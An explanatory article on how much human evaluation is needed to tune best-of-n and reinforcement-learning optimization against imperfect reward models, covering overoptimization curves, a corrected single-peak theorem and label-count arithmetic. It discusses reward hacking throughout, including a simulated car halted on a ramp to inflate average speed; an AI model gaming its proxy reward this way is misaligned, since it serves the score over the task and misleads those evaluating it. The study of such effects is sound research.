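# How Much Human Evaluation Is Needed to Set How Hard an AI System Optimizes a Proxy

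## Proxy rewards, optimization strength and the point where more stops helping

Developers who want an AI system to give better answers usually optimize it against a computable score, called the proxy reward, because the quality they care about has no formula and people are too slow and expensive to judge every output. The proxy reward stands in for true quality (also called true or gold reward), which a team can measure by asking people to compare outputs. Because the two never match exactly, pushing a system harder toward a high proxy reward tends to improve true quality at first and, past some point, to damage it. The proxy reward keeps rising during this decline, so developers can find the best setting only by collecting new judgements of true quality.

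### Reward models and two ways to optimize against them

The most common proxy for language models is a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people prefer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built one for summaries of Reddit posts. Their labellers read a post and two summaries and chose the better summary; each choice is one label. The researchers used about 65,000 labels to train a language model with an extra output layer to give each summary y of a post x a numerical score, r(x, y). Training adjusted these scores until 1/(1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))) was as close as possible to the probability that a person prefers y to y′. Only the difference between two scores is therefore meaningful. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split, and if they differ by 2, it predicts that people choose the higher-scoring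 summary 88% of the time.

Best-of-n uses the reward model without any further training. The system draws n answers to the same prompt from the original model, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning changes the original model itself: it writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers likelier. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty, so that the quantity they maximized was

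r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

where π₀(y|x) is the probability of answer y under the original model and π(y|x) its probability under the model in training. The penalty grows as training favours answers that the original model would rarely have produced. It keeps outputs close to the kind on which the reward model learned its scores.

Each method has at least one setting for optimization strength, which is how hard it pursues the proxy. In best-of-n the setting is n. In reinforcement learning the settings are the number of training steps and β, with a smaller β allowing stronger optimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies softer variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n picks among the n candidates at random, with probability proportional to e^(λr), so λ = 0 ignores the proxy and a very large λ gives ordinary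 best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson uses a random number of candidates, with the average set by a parameter μ. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a team also optimizes a proxy when it keeps rewriting a system's instructions to raise its score from an automatic judge. The team's optimization budget then consists of edits, examples and search time.

### Measuring how far the system has moved

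Sample counts, penalties and training steps have no common unit. KL divergence supplies one, within limits. It is the average, over answers y from the optimized system, of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], and it equals zero when the optimized system answers exactly as the original model does. (Logarithms are natural, which makes the unit the nat.)

For best-of-n a short calculation gives its value. Rank all the answers the original model might produce by proxy reward, and write u for an answer's position in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draw lands anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The best of n draws lands at u with density n·u^(n−1), so the log ratio at u is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u under that density is −1/n, and hence

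KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The calculation assumes that no two draws coincide. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) that the formula is in general an upper bound. For instance, a model that always gives the same answer has a KL of zero for any n.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses d = √KL because KL behaves like a squared distance. In best-of-n sampling, d grows slowly with the number of samples per prompt. A thousand samples give a KL of 5.9 and a d of 2.4, while sixty thousand give a KL of 10.0 and a d of 3.2.

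KL is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Gao and colleagues found that it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning without a penalty, but only with log n in best-of-n. One badly over-optimized summarizer in Stiennon and colleagues' study had a KL of 250, which best-of-n could not approach at any practical n. They also found that when the two methods reached the same average proxy reward, labellers rated them about equally, although the reinforcement-learning model had moved much further from the original. A value of d that is safe for one method may therefore not be safe for the other.

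### The curve

The decline first appeared in work with human judges. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers against an early version of their reward model, each with a different β, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse while the reward model kept predicting improvement, until its predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. They also used best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, to compare optimizing for their reward models with optimizing for ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner under ROUGE, and at a much lower level.

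Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the hacking threshold. Beyond it, stronger optimization lowers true quality even though the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but that reward differs somewhat from the actual goal.

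Gao and colleagues turned the observation into formulas, and they did it without people. To estimate how often people prefer one system's outputs to another's takes many labels; the differences of interest are small, which multiplies the number; and fitting a curve takes such an estimate at many points along it. They judged this too expensive. So a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which went to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and it then scored what came out of optimizing against each proxy. With the original model's average score set to zero, its verdicts followed

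- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are fitted constants (this β has nothing to do with the penalty above). Roughly, α is the rate at which optimization pays at the start and β the rate at which the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The logarithmic form cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, and Gao and colleagues say so; they kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

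The best-of-n formula has good support within their setup. They chose it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results when they then ran n up to 60,000. Its constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty did not raise the true score reached at a given KL. It only kept the run from moving further along the curve, much as stopping early would, though they suspect that this result depends on their training settings.

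The curve is an average over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can differ greatly from it. Gao and colleagues print the answers that one small proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the selected answer was a sponge, which the 6-billion-parameter judge scored at 0.48. At n = 100 it was a sentence about a tornado, with nearly four times the sponge answer's proxy reward but a true score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a remark about potholes, which the judge scored above the sponge. Anyone measuring the curve with human labels therefore has to spread them over many prompts.

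### How far later work confirms the shape

The same rise and fall has appeared with newer models and other kinds of proxy. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models against written checklists graded by a cheap language model. The strength setting was the length of the training run. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, about twenty times as expensive, graded answers to a separate set of medical questions. The score from the stronger model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and was lower after another 360 steps, while the cheap grader's score climbed to 72%. On science questions the fall was much steeper, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

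Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons and saw quality rise and then fall under best-of-n. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the Gao design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and n up to 8,192. Their main finding is that the height of the peak grows in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They write that performance beyond the peak "can plateau or degrade". Aouad and colleagues and a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), both cite earlier experiments in which methods that train directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization, declined in the same way at high KL.

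*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026), however, examined 65 combinations of task and reward model and found only one in which correctness rose to a peak and then fell by a statistically clear margin. It used problems whose answers a program can check, with n up to 32. The exception was a 7-billion-parameter reward model on programming problems, which did best at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. Three other combinations, also on programming problems, reduced correctness from the second sample onward, with losses of between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

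These results are compatible. An imperfect proxy need not produce a peak in true quality. As Wahi notes, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks the answers correctly, and best-of-n depends only on the ranking. Under certain mathematical assumptions, Khalaf and colleagues list four possible courses for true quality as optimization strength increases: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and decline from the start. The experiments that found a peak mostly used weak proxies or optimized very strongly, whereas Gui and colleagues stopped at 32 samples. They warn that a curve still rising at the end of the tested range may not keep rising beyond it.

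A second reservation is that only one of these experiments, that of Stiennon and colleagues, used human judges. The others used a larger model or a program as the standard of truth, which made thousands of measurements practical but leaves open how the curves would look if people did the judging. Gao and colleagues list this among the limits of their own work, since their judge and their proxies were models of the same family and may fail in the same ways.

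A team tuning a real system should therefore consider a single peak likely, but allow that the best setting may be at one end of the range.

### The task, and an invented example

True quality at strength d is f(d), and d* is the strength at which f is highest. A team that settles on another strength d′ falls short by f(d*) − f(d′), which is known as simple regret in the optimization literature. The team has to keep this shortfall small when it can only estimate f by paying for labels. Each label is a yes or a no and carries very little information. A team's label budget is the number of labels it can afford for choosing or rechecking a setting.

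A made-up curve gives the later arithmetic something fixed to work on. Suppose a team uses best-of-n, shows people one answer from the optimized system and one from the original model, and asks which is better. Let the chance that a person prefers the optimized answer be

f(d) = 0.50 + 0.16d − 0.05d², for d from 0 to 2.4.

At d = 0 the two systems are identical, so preferences split evenly. The gain over 0.50 has the form Gao and colleagues fitted for best-of-n, with α = 0.16 and β = 0.05, although their formula describes a score, not a preference rate. The slope, 0.16 − 0.10d, reaches zero at d = 1.6, where f = 0.50 + 0.256 − 0.128 = 0.628. At that point KL = 1.6² = 2.56, and solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 2.56 gives n ≈ 34. The upper end of the range, d = 2.4, corresponds to n ≈ 860.

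| n | KL | d | Chance that people prefer the optimized answer | Shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 12.8 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.561 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.596 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.619 | 0.9 |
| 34 | 2.56 | 1.60 | 0.628 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.623 | 0.5 |
| 300 | 4.71 | 2.17 | 0.612 | 1.6 |
| 860 | 5.76 | 2.40 | 0.596 | 3.2 |

Four samples per prompt achieve three quarters of the available gain, and 860 samples do no better than four. The example is also relevant to the results of Gui and colleagues, because a test that stopped at n = 32, where d is 1.58, would have shown this curve rising throughout.

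Completing the square gives f(d) = 0.628 − 0.05(d − 1.6)², so missing the peak by a distance e lowers f by 0.05e². For a shortfall under one percentage point, 0.05e² must be below 0.01, so e must be below √0.2, or about 0.45. That allows any d between 1.15 and 2.05, which corresponds to n from about 9 to 178. This interval for d covers 37% of its range, so a team that picked d uniformly at random would succeed more than a third of the time. For a shortfall under a tenth of a point, e must be below √0.02, or about 0.14, and n must be between about 22 and 55.

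Limiting the shortfall is thus a very different task from locating the peak. Because the curve is flat at the top, small errors in location add almost nothing to the shortfall and are almost impossible to detect. Halving the distance to the peak divides the difference that labellers would have to reveal by four. A team that wanted to know whether n = 30 or n = 34 was better would have to detect a difference of about 8 preferences in 100,000. If it would accept a loss of one preference in a hundred, it would only need to rule out the two ends of the range. The number of labels needed therefore depends first on the shortfall the team is willing to accept, and the team has to choose that figure before it can estimate how many labels any search method would need.

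## When true quality has a single peak

Methods that look for the best setting with few labels assume that true quality rises to one peak and only falls after it. Suppose labellers clearly prefer a system's answers at n = 30 to its answers at n = 10. If there is only one peak, it must lie above n = 10, so the team doesn't need to label answers at any smaller setting. The team can't skip those settings if there could be two peaks, because the higher one might be at n = 3. Methods that climb step by step also depend on the assumption, since they stop at whichever peak they reach. Fitting a downward-opening parabola depends on it too, because the parabola has one peak whatever the data. Without the assumption, a team has to measure the whole range at intervals narrow enough to catch any peak it cares about.

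For best-of-n, the team can plot quality against either n or d. Both curves have the same number of peaks because d always increases with n.

### A theorem that claims too much

In their Theorem 1, Khalaf and colleagues state that expected true quality changes direction at most once as the optimization setting increases. The theorem covers methods they call greedy, such as best-of-n, in which a higher setting makes high-scoring answers more likely. Its only assumption about true quality is that it stays within fixed limits. The path of expected quality depends on how true quality changes with proxy rank among the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring answers. If true quality rises with rank in both groups, stronger optimization always helps. If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, expected quality climbs to a peak and then falls. If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, expected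 quality falls and then rises. If it falls in both groups, expected quality declines from the start.

As stated, the theorem is false, and a small calculation is enough to show it. With u again standing for an answer's rank by proxy reward, let true quality be 1 for ranks between 0.9 and 0.999 and for ranks above 0.99999, and let it be 0 everywhere else. The best of n draws lands below rank b with probability bⁿ, so it lands between a and b with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. Expected quality is therefore

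V(n) = (0.999ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ) + (1 − 0.99999ⁿ).

| n | 1 | 50 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true quality | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

The curve turns down at n = 45 and up again near n = 4,650. This would happen if most high-scoring answers were good, a small number of worthless answers scored higher, and a few excellent answers scored highest. A team that increased n from 1 for as long as quality improved would stop at 45, but a team that started at n = 10,000 would keep increasing n and move further from 45.

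The abrupt jumps in quality do not cause the collapse. Rounding them off and tilting the flat stretches very slightly upward would make quality rise at both ends of the ranking, so the theorem would predict steady improvement, but the curve would still collapse between 45 and 4,650.

The error is in one step of the proof. The rate at which expected quality changes is the average of the product of the quality at each rank and a term for how fast that rank becomes more likely. Khalaf and colleagues apply a classical result that the average of a fixed function changes sign no more often than the function does. But their product is not fixed, because its second term changes with the setting. Taken literally, the step would also rule out a rise followed by a fall, which is the pattern they wanted to explain. In their NeurIPS 2025 slides, they repeat the claim that there is at most one extremum,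 without adding a condition on true quality.

### The condition that repairs it

Gui and colleagues prove a weaker statement. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at proxy rank u. The curve over n never has more turning points than Q. In the example above, Q rises, falls and rises again, so both Q and the curve over n have two turning points. If Q has a single peak, the curve over n has at most one, and if Q never falls, neither does the curve.

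The result also covers preference rates, as in the invented example, where Q(u) is the chance that a person prefers an answer at rank u to a fresh answer from the original model.

The proof starts from the value of one extra sample. A new draw matters only if it beats the best so far. For any rank u, the probability that the first n draws all fall below u and the next lands above it is uⁿ(1 − u). Adding up the changes in Q over all ranks, with these weights, gives the gain:

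V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

In the counterexample Q changes at only three ranks, and the integral reduces to

0.1 × 0.9ⁿ − 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.00001 × 0.99999ⁿ.

The coefficients' signs run plus, minus, plus, so they change twice. Descartes' rule of signs says that a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as its coefficients have sign changes, and a similar rule holds for sums of exponentials like this one. The gain can therefore change sign at most twice. When Q varies continuously, substituting u = e^(−t) turns uⁿ into e^(−nt) and the integral into a Laplace transform, and the same rule applies.

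The rule has a short proof. We treat n as a continuous number and group the changes in Q into blocks of like sign. We then choose the rank c that separates the last two blocks, divide the gain by cⁿ, which doesn't move its zeros, and differentiate with respect to n. This multiplies each contribution by log(u/c), which is negative below c and positive above. Every block below c flips its sign, so the last two blocks now have the same sign and there is one fewer sign change. By Rolle's theorem, a smooth function has at most one more zero than its derivative. Repeating the step removes the sign changes one at a time until all the terms have the same sign, and such a sum has no zeros.

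For a single-peaked Q there is a shorter argument. Let u* be the rank where Q peaks, and divide the gain from an extra sample by u*ⁿ. As n grows, the contributions from below u* are positive and shrink, while those from above are negative and grow in magnitude. So once an extra sample stops helping, no later one helps, and a search can use the sign of a local difference to tell whether the best n is larger or smaller.

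The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the n at which a peak occurs roughly indicates where in the proxy's ranking quality begins to fall. In the invented example, the peak at n = 34 suggests that this happens around the 97th percentile.

In practice, the condition is most likely to fail because Q is an average over prompts. Gui and colleagues note that each prompt can have one peak while the average has several, for instance if easy prompts peak early and hard ones late. A curve that a team measures on one model's answers also may not hold for another's. On programming problems, Gui and colleagues looked at the four answers out of every 32 that one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored highest. These were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than the average answer when Llama-3-8B wrote the answers, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku wrote them.

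### How the proxy's errors shape the curve

Whether Q has one peak depends on the kind of error in the proxy. In the simplest model, the proxy reward is true quality plus an error that is independent of quality, and quality has a fixed maximum. A very high score can come from high quality or from a large error. How strongly the score indicates quality depends on how much less likely a slightly larger error is. Gui and colleagues work through the main cases.

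| Errors in the proxy | Quality of the highest-scoring answers | Curve over n |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, equally large for all answers | approaches the maximum | never falls |
| Laplace, equally large for all answers | settles above the average | rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed, equally large for all answers | returns to the average | rises, then falls back |
| Gaussian, largest for the worst answers | approaches the minimum | can end below the original model |

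If errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, attributing one more unit of a score s to quality and one less to error multiplies the likelihood by roughly e^(s/σ²). This factor grows without limit as s increases, so at extreme scores only the best answers remain plausible. But improvement is slow. If quality varies continuously, its distance from the maximum shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log n).

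Laplace errors have a density that falls exponentially, with some scale b. If correct answers count as 1 and wrong ones as 0, any high score multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the same factor, e^(1/b). If half of all answers are correct and b = 1, the odds that a top-scoring answer is correct are e to 1, or a probability of 73%, and drawing more samples does not raise that probability.

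With heavy-tailed errors, such as those with a Student-t distribution, the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. The factor approaches 1 as scores rise, so an extreme score gives almost no information about quality. Best-of-n with a very large n therefore does no better than a random draw (n = 1), and the best n lies between the two. For answers that are right or wrong with equal probability, Gui and colleagues calculated the best n as 5, 11 and 22 to 24 for Student-t errors with 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees mean heavier tails). Tripling the size of the errors hardly changed these values.

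The existence of a best n does not guarantee that the curve over n has a single peak. Very low scores are as uninformative as very high ones, so as the score increases, Q starts at the average, dips, climbs and falls back. Because Q turns twice, the theorem allows at most two turning points in the curve over n. That curve rises at first, because the higher-scoring of two answers is better on average than a random one, and it eventually falls. It must therefore turn an odd number of times, so it turns only once and has a single peak.

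Errors that vary in size with quality can do more damage. If the proxy is least reliable on bad answers, the most extreme scores come mainly from bad answers, because their errors vary most. At a high score s, differences in spread affect the log-likelihood in proportion to s², while differences in quality affect it only in proportion to s. As n grows, best-of-n therefore picks the worst answers more often, even though every error is Gaussian.

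Gui and colleagues mapped these patterns in simulations with n up to 512. They tested 162 cases, combining nine kinds of error, six levels of correlation between proxy and true quality, and three distributions of quality. When quality was uniformly distributed, true quality never fell with Gaussian errors and never clearly fell with Laplace errors. It clearly fell at every correlation with the four heaviest-tailed Student-t distributions. With the lightest-tailed, which had 30 degrees of freedom, it kept rising up to n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

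A more accurate proxy delayed the fall in true quality but did not prevent it. At 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the loss after the peak from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true quality. When errors were largest on bad answers, true quality fell in four of six cases, and in the worst case it ended below the level of random selection. In one of those four, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so true quality can fall even when a reward model scores well on the usual test.

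One clear example comes from real reward models. Gui and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter language model write 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 simpler word problems. Four reward models scored the answers, once with the question and once without. Of the 16 resulting curves, only one fell by a statistically clear margin, that of Tulu-3 8B on the competition problems without the question. Correctness peaked at n = 4 and had fallen 6.0 percentage points by n = 256. Q also turned down, as the theorem requires. The 1% of answers it scored highest were correct 3.1 points less often than average, whereas with the question they had been correct 5.4 points more often. The fall disappeared when the researchers put a placeholder where the question had been, so the altered chat format may have mattered more than the missing question.

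### What a pool of samples cannot exclude

A rising curve gives no assurance beyond the tested range, as a simple bound shows. Suppose two proxies have the same Q except among the top fraction δ of answers. Their curves can differ at n only because of cases where at least one of the n draws lands in that fraction. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is at most nδ.

In the invented example, the range ends at n = 860. Suppose the proxy had a severe fault that affected only the top 1 in 100,000 answers. At n = 860, the chance of drawing such an answer is 0.9%, so the fault could change the preference rate by at most 0.9 percentage points. At n = 100,000, the chance is 63%, and the fault could undo everything the team had gained. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that for a pool of any size, there is a Q that matches the observed curve arbitrarily closely up to that size and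 later returns to the average. Even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors has this effect, and reducing that share delays the fall but does not prevent it.

The result limits extrapolation more than search. A team that never plans to use more than 860 samples does not need to know what happens at 100,000, but it would need to search again before extending the range.

### Reinforcement learning

None of the theorems above directly covers training, which can make answers common that the original model would have produced once in a billion attempts. The theorems rely on best-of-n selecting ranks with density n·u^(n−1), whatever the reward model, and training has no such formula. The answers a training run favours depend on the data, the optimizer and the model, and two runs that have moved equally far from the original model may favour different ones. Wahi makes the related point that a small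 change can concentrate on an exploit close to the original model's behaviour, while a large one can move to answers that the proxy judges accurately.

The exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective, which training only approximates, gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x)·e^(r/β). Khalaf and colleagues call this formula unrealizable in practice. At this optimum, if average quality for one prompt has a single peak when plotted against score, expected quality cannot have a valley between two peaks as β decreases. As the score rises, quality goes at most from below any level c to above it and back below. Because the weights are exponential in the score, the rule of signs applies again, so as β decreases, expected quality must follow the same pattern. A valley between two peaks would require it to go from above some level to below it and back above. This guarantee does not extend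 to an average over prompts, since each prompt can peak at a different β.

A KL penalty does not make heavy-tailed errors safe either, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso argued in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Suppose 1% of a model's answers are redirected to the top e^(−100) fraction of the proxy's ranking. The KL divergence from the original model is at most 0.01 × 100 = 1. If the probability of an error larger than s falls as 1/s³, those answers score around e^33, and the average proxy reward rises by more than a trillion. The other 99% of answers are unchanged, so true quality barely changes. No real reward model gives such scores, but the example shows that a small KL divergence does not by itself imply a small error in the proxy reward.

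The case for a single peak in reinforcement learning therefore rests on experiments, such as the fitted curves of Gao and colleagues and the checklist-trained models of Yang and colleagues. Earlier work by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) complicates that case. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they trained small simulated agents to control traffic, set epidemic restrictions, dose insulin and play an Atari game, using nine flawed proxy rewards and mainly varying the size of the agent's neural network. With five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the network grew, and in four of those the fall was sudden.

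One of the sudden falls occurred on a simulated highway, where the proxy rewarded high average speed and the real aim was short journeys. Smaller networks let a car merge from the ramp, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training in the Atari game. True reward rose with the proxy at first and then declined, although enlarging the network had caused no decline with either of the game's proxies. True reward can therefore peak as one measure of optimization strength increases without peaking as another does.

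Quality can have a single peak and still fall suddenly beyond it, in which case overshooting can do serious harm. In the invented example, a team that misses the peak by 0.45 in d, in either direction, loses one percentage point. If quality collapsed just beyond the peak, the same miss on the high side could wipe out the entire gain, and comparisons at lower settings would have shown only steady improvement.

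## How much one human judgement reveals

Suppose a team knows that people prefer answers from the better of two settings 51% of the time but does not know which setting is better. It shows a labeller one answer from each, and the labeller picks the answer from setting A. The probability that A is the better setting rises from 50% to 51%. If people preferred the better setting 60% of the time, the same label would raise it to 60%. A label therefore reveals little when two settings are close in quality, and near the end of a search a team has to choose between close settings.

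### How many labels a comparison takes

In the most direct design, a head-to-head comparison, the team draws a fresh prompt for each label and asks a person to choose between an answer from setting A and an answer from setting B. The label is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. If A wins with probability p, the variance of one label is σ² = p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and still 0.24 when p = 0.6. After m labels, A's share of the wins has a standard error of σ/√m.

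A standard test with 95% confidence reports a difference when that share is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. If the settings are equally good, chance produces a false report 5% of the time. The team also wants to notice a real difference Δ, and the usual target is to do so 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. A's share varies around 0.5 + Δ, and in 80% of cases it comes out no lower than 0.84 standard errors below that value. So Δ has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, and hence

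m = 2.80² σ²/Δ² = 7.84 σ²/Δ².

For a difference of one percentage point (Δ = 0.01) and σ² = 0.25, the formula gives 19,600 labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) extends the formula to studies that add AI predictions to human labels.

A team can instead compare each setting with a fixed baseline, such as the original model, and subtract one preference rate from the other. Both rates now contain sampling error, so the variance of the difference doubles and each setting needs 39,200 labels. The total is 78,400, four times the head-to-head figure. (Near the peak of the invented example σ² is 0.234, which lowers the requirement to about 36,700 per setting.)

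| Difference, in percentage points | Head-to-head labels | Labels per setting against a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 196 | 392 |
| 5 | 784 | 1,568 |
| 3 | 2,180 | 4,360 |
| 1 | 19,600 | 39,200 |
| 0.5 | 78,400 | 156,800 |
| 0.1 | 1,960,000 | 3,920,000 |

A one-point difference in win rate against a baseline corresponds to a head-to-head win rate about one point above 50%. If people prefer two settings to the original model 62.8% and 61.8% of the time, the formula that reward models use to turn scores into preferences predicts that the first setting beats the second 51.1% of the time.

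Baseline comparisons still have a practical advantage, because they put every setting on one scale. Comparing every pair of six settings takes fifteen comparisons, and a seventh setting adds six more. With a baseline, the seventh setting needs only one new batch of labels. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) notes that the number of possible pairs also grows quadratically when the judge is an AI.

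Ratings also put every setting on one scale. Stiennon and colleagues mostly collected comparisons, but they used a seven-point scale for summaries of news articles because their systems' summaries differed so much in length that they were hard to compare directly. A seven-point rating can carry more information than a yes or a no. If ratings follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, a one-point difference in preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.035s between average ratings, and the formula then gives 12,500 ratings per setting. This assumes everything that makes ratings vary also affects comparisons. But some prompts are harder than others and some raters are stricter, and both effects cancel when one person compares two answers to the same prompt. If these effects account for half the variance of the ratings, the requirement doubles to 25,000 per setting, or 50,000 in all.

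### Why labels tell less near the peak

In the invented example, missing the peak by e costs 0.05e². Putting that difference into the head-to-head formula gives

m = 1.96/(0.05e²)² = 784/e⁴.

When the setting and the peak differ by 1 in d, a team needs 784 labels to distinguish them. It needs about 12,500 labels when the difference is 0.5 and about 200,000 when it is 0.25. Each halving of the difference multiplies the number of labels by 16. A team would need more than 300 million labels to tell n = 30 from n = 34.

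A search that compares two settings a fixed distance apart has a milder version of the problem. For settings separated by h, with their midpoint at distance c from the peak, the difference in preference rate is 0.1ch. With h = 0.4, the team needs 1,225 labels when c is 1, 4,900 when c is 0.5, and 19,600 when c is 0.25. If the two settings lie at equal distances on either side of the peak, they are equally good, and no number of labels will distinguish them. Doubling h at the same midpoint divides the number of labels needed by four.

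Still, a team that can't tell two settings apart after 20,000 labels can use either one and will probably lose less than a point.

### Disagreement between labellers

Labellers often disagree, even after careful training. In the data that Stiennon and colleagues used to train their reward models, two labellers shown the same pair of summaries chose the same one 72% of the time. Agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65 to 85%. It was lowest when the least proficient labellers compared two summaries from the same optimized model, a task much like comparing neighbouring settings. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time on one set of pairs, and about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, had crowdworkers compare answers to everyday instructions, and found that one worker matched the majority of three others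 66% of the time.

The sample sizes above already allow for disagreement between people, because f(d) is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the optimized answer. Disagreement matters separately when a team considers asking several people about the same pair. Let pᵢ be the chance that a random labeller prefers the first answer in pair i. Two labellers agree on that pair with probability 1 − 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so if the average agreement rate is A, disagreement within pairs contributes (1 − A)/2 to the variance of a label. With A = 0.72 and an overall split close to even, that is 0.14 of the total 0.25. The remaining 0.11, or 44%, comes from differences between pairs. For an even split, this share is 2A − 1.

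More labels on one pair reduce only the 0.14. A team that collects k labels per pair needs 1 + (k − 1)(2A − 1) times as many labels in total as it would with one label per pair. For k = 3 the multiple is 1.88, so three labels on one pair give about as much information as 1.6 labels on separate pairs.

Measurements by Stiennon and colleagues support this. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The margin over the 50% expected by chance therefore grew from 22 to 27 percentage points, a factor of 1.23. The number of labels needed falls with the square of this margin, so the gain is equivalent to collecting 1.5 times as many labels, but it costs three times as much. They usually collected one label per comparison and gave every labeller a shared pool of questions, 10–20% of the total, to check consistency. Repeated labelling is useful for such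 checks, or when a team has few suitable prompts. It does not help if all the labellers are misled in the same direction.

A team comparing two settings with a baseline needs fewer labels if it uses the same prompts and the same baseline answers for both. A weak baseline answer then tends to lose to both settings, and this shared variation cancels when the team subtracts one win rate from the other. If the two sets of labels have correlation c, the number of labels needed falls by a fraction c. If the two settings give equally attractive answers to every prompt and different people judge them, the correlation is 2A − 1 = 0.44, and the 39,200 labels per setting fall to about 22,000. The total of about 44,000 is still more than twice what a head-to-head comparison needs.

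### The cost of the simplest plan

The simplest way to choose a setting is to try several at regular intervals and keep the one with the best result. In the invented example, a team could test d = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4, which correspond to n of about 2, 4, 10, 34, 147 and 860. The team doesn't need labels at d = 0, where the preference rate is known to be 50%. The six shortfalls are 7.2, 3.2, 0.8, 0, 0.8 and 3.2 percentage points.

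The team loses more than a point only if it picks 0.4, 0.8 or 2.4. The first is so poor that it will almost never win. For 0.8 or 2.4 to win, its measured rate has to beat that of 1.6 despite a true gap of 0.032. To hold the risk at 2.5% for each, the gap must be 1.96 standard errors of the difference between two measured rates. The variances of single labels at the two settings add up to 0.474, so

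m = 1.96² × 0.474/0.032² ≈ 1,800 labels per setting,

or about 11,000 in all.

This is far below the 39,200 per setting in the table because the team can afford to confuse 1.2 with 1.6.

Numerical integration gives an actual risk near 1% for this curve, lower than the 5% estimate, because a poor setting would also have to beat 1.2 and 2.0. But the curve's peak happens to fall exactly on one of the six settings. If it fell at d = 1.4, midway between two of them, the team would have about a 12% chance of picking a setting that falls 1.8 points short. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,400 labels per setting, or 20,000 in all. So 11,000 labels give roughly 95% confidence only when the grid fits the curve reasonably well.

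The plan also wastes labels. About 360 labels per setting would be enough to distinguish d = 0.4 from the peak with the same 2.5% risk, but the team collects 1,800 at d = 0.4. A method that moved labels away from poor settings as results came in could be more efficient.

### How many labels human-judged studies used

Gao and colleagues replaced people with a model because of the expense of human labels. By the formula, measuring ten points on a curve, each with a standard error of half a percentage point, takes 10,000 labels per point and 100,000 in all.

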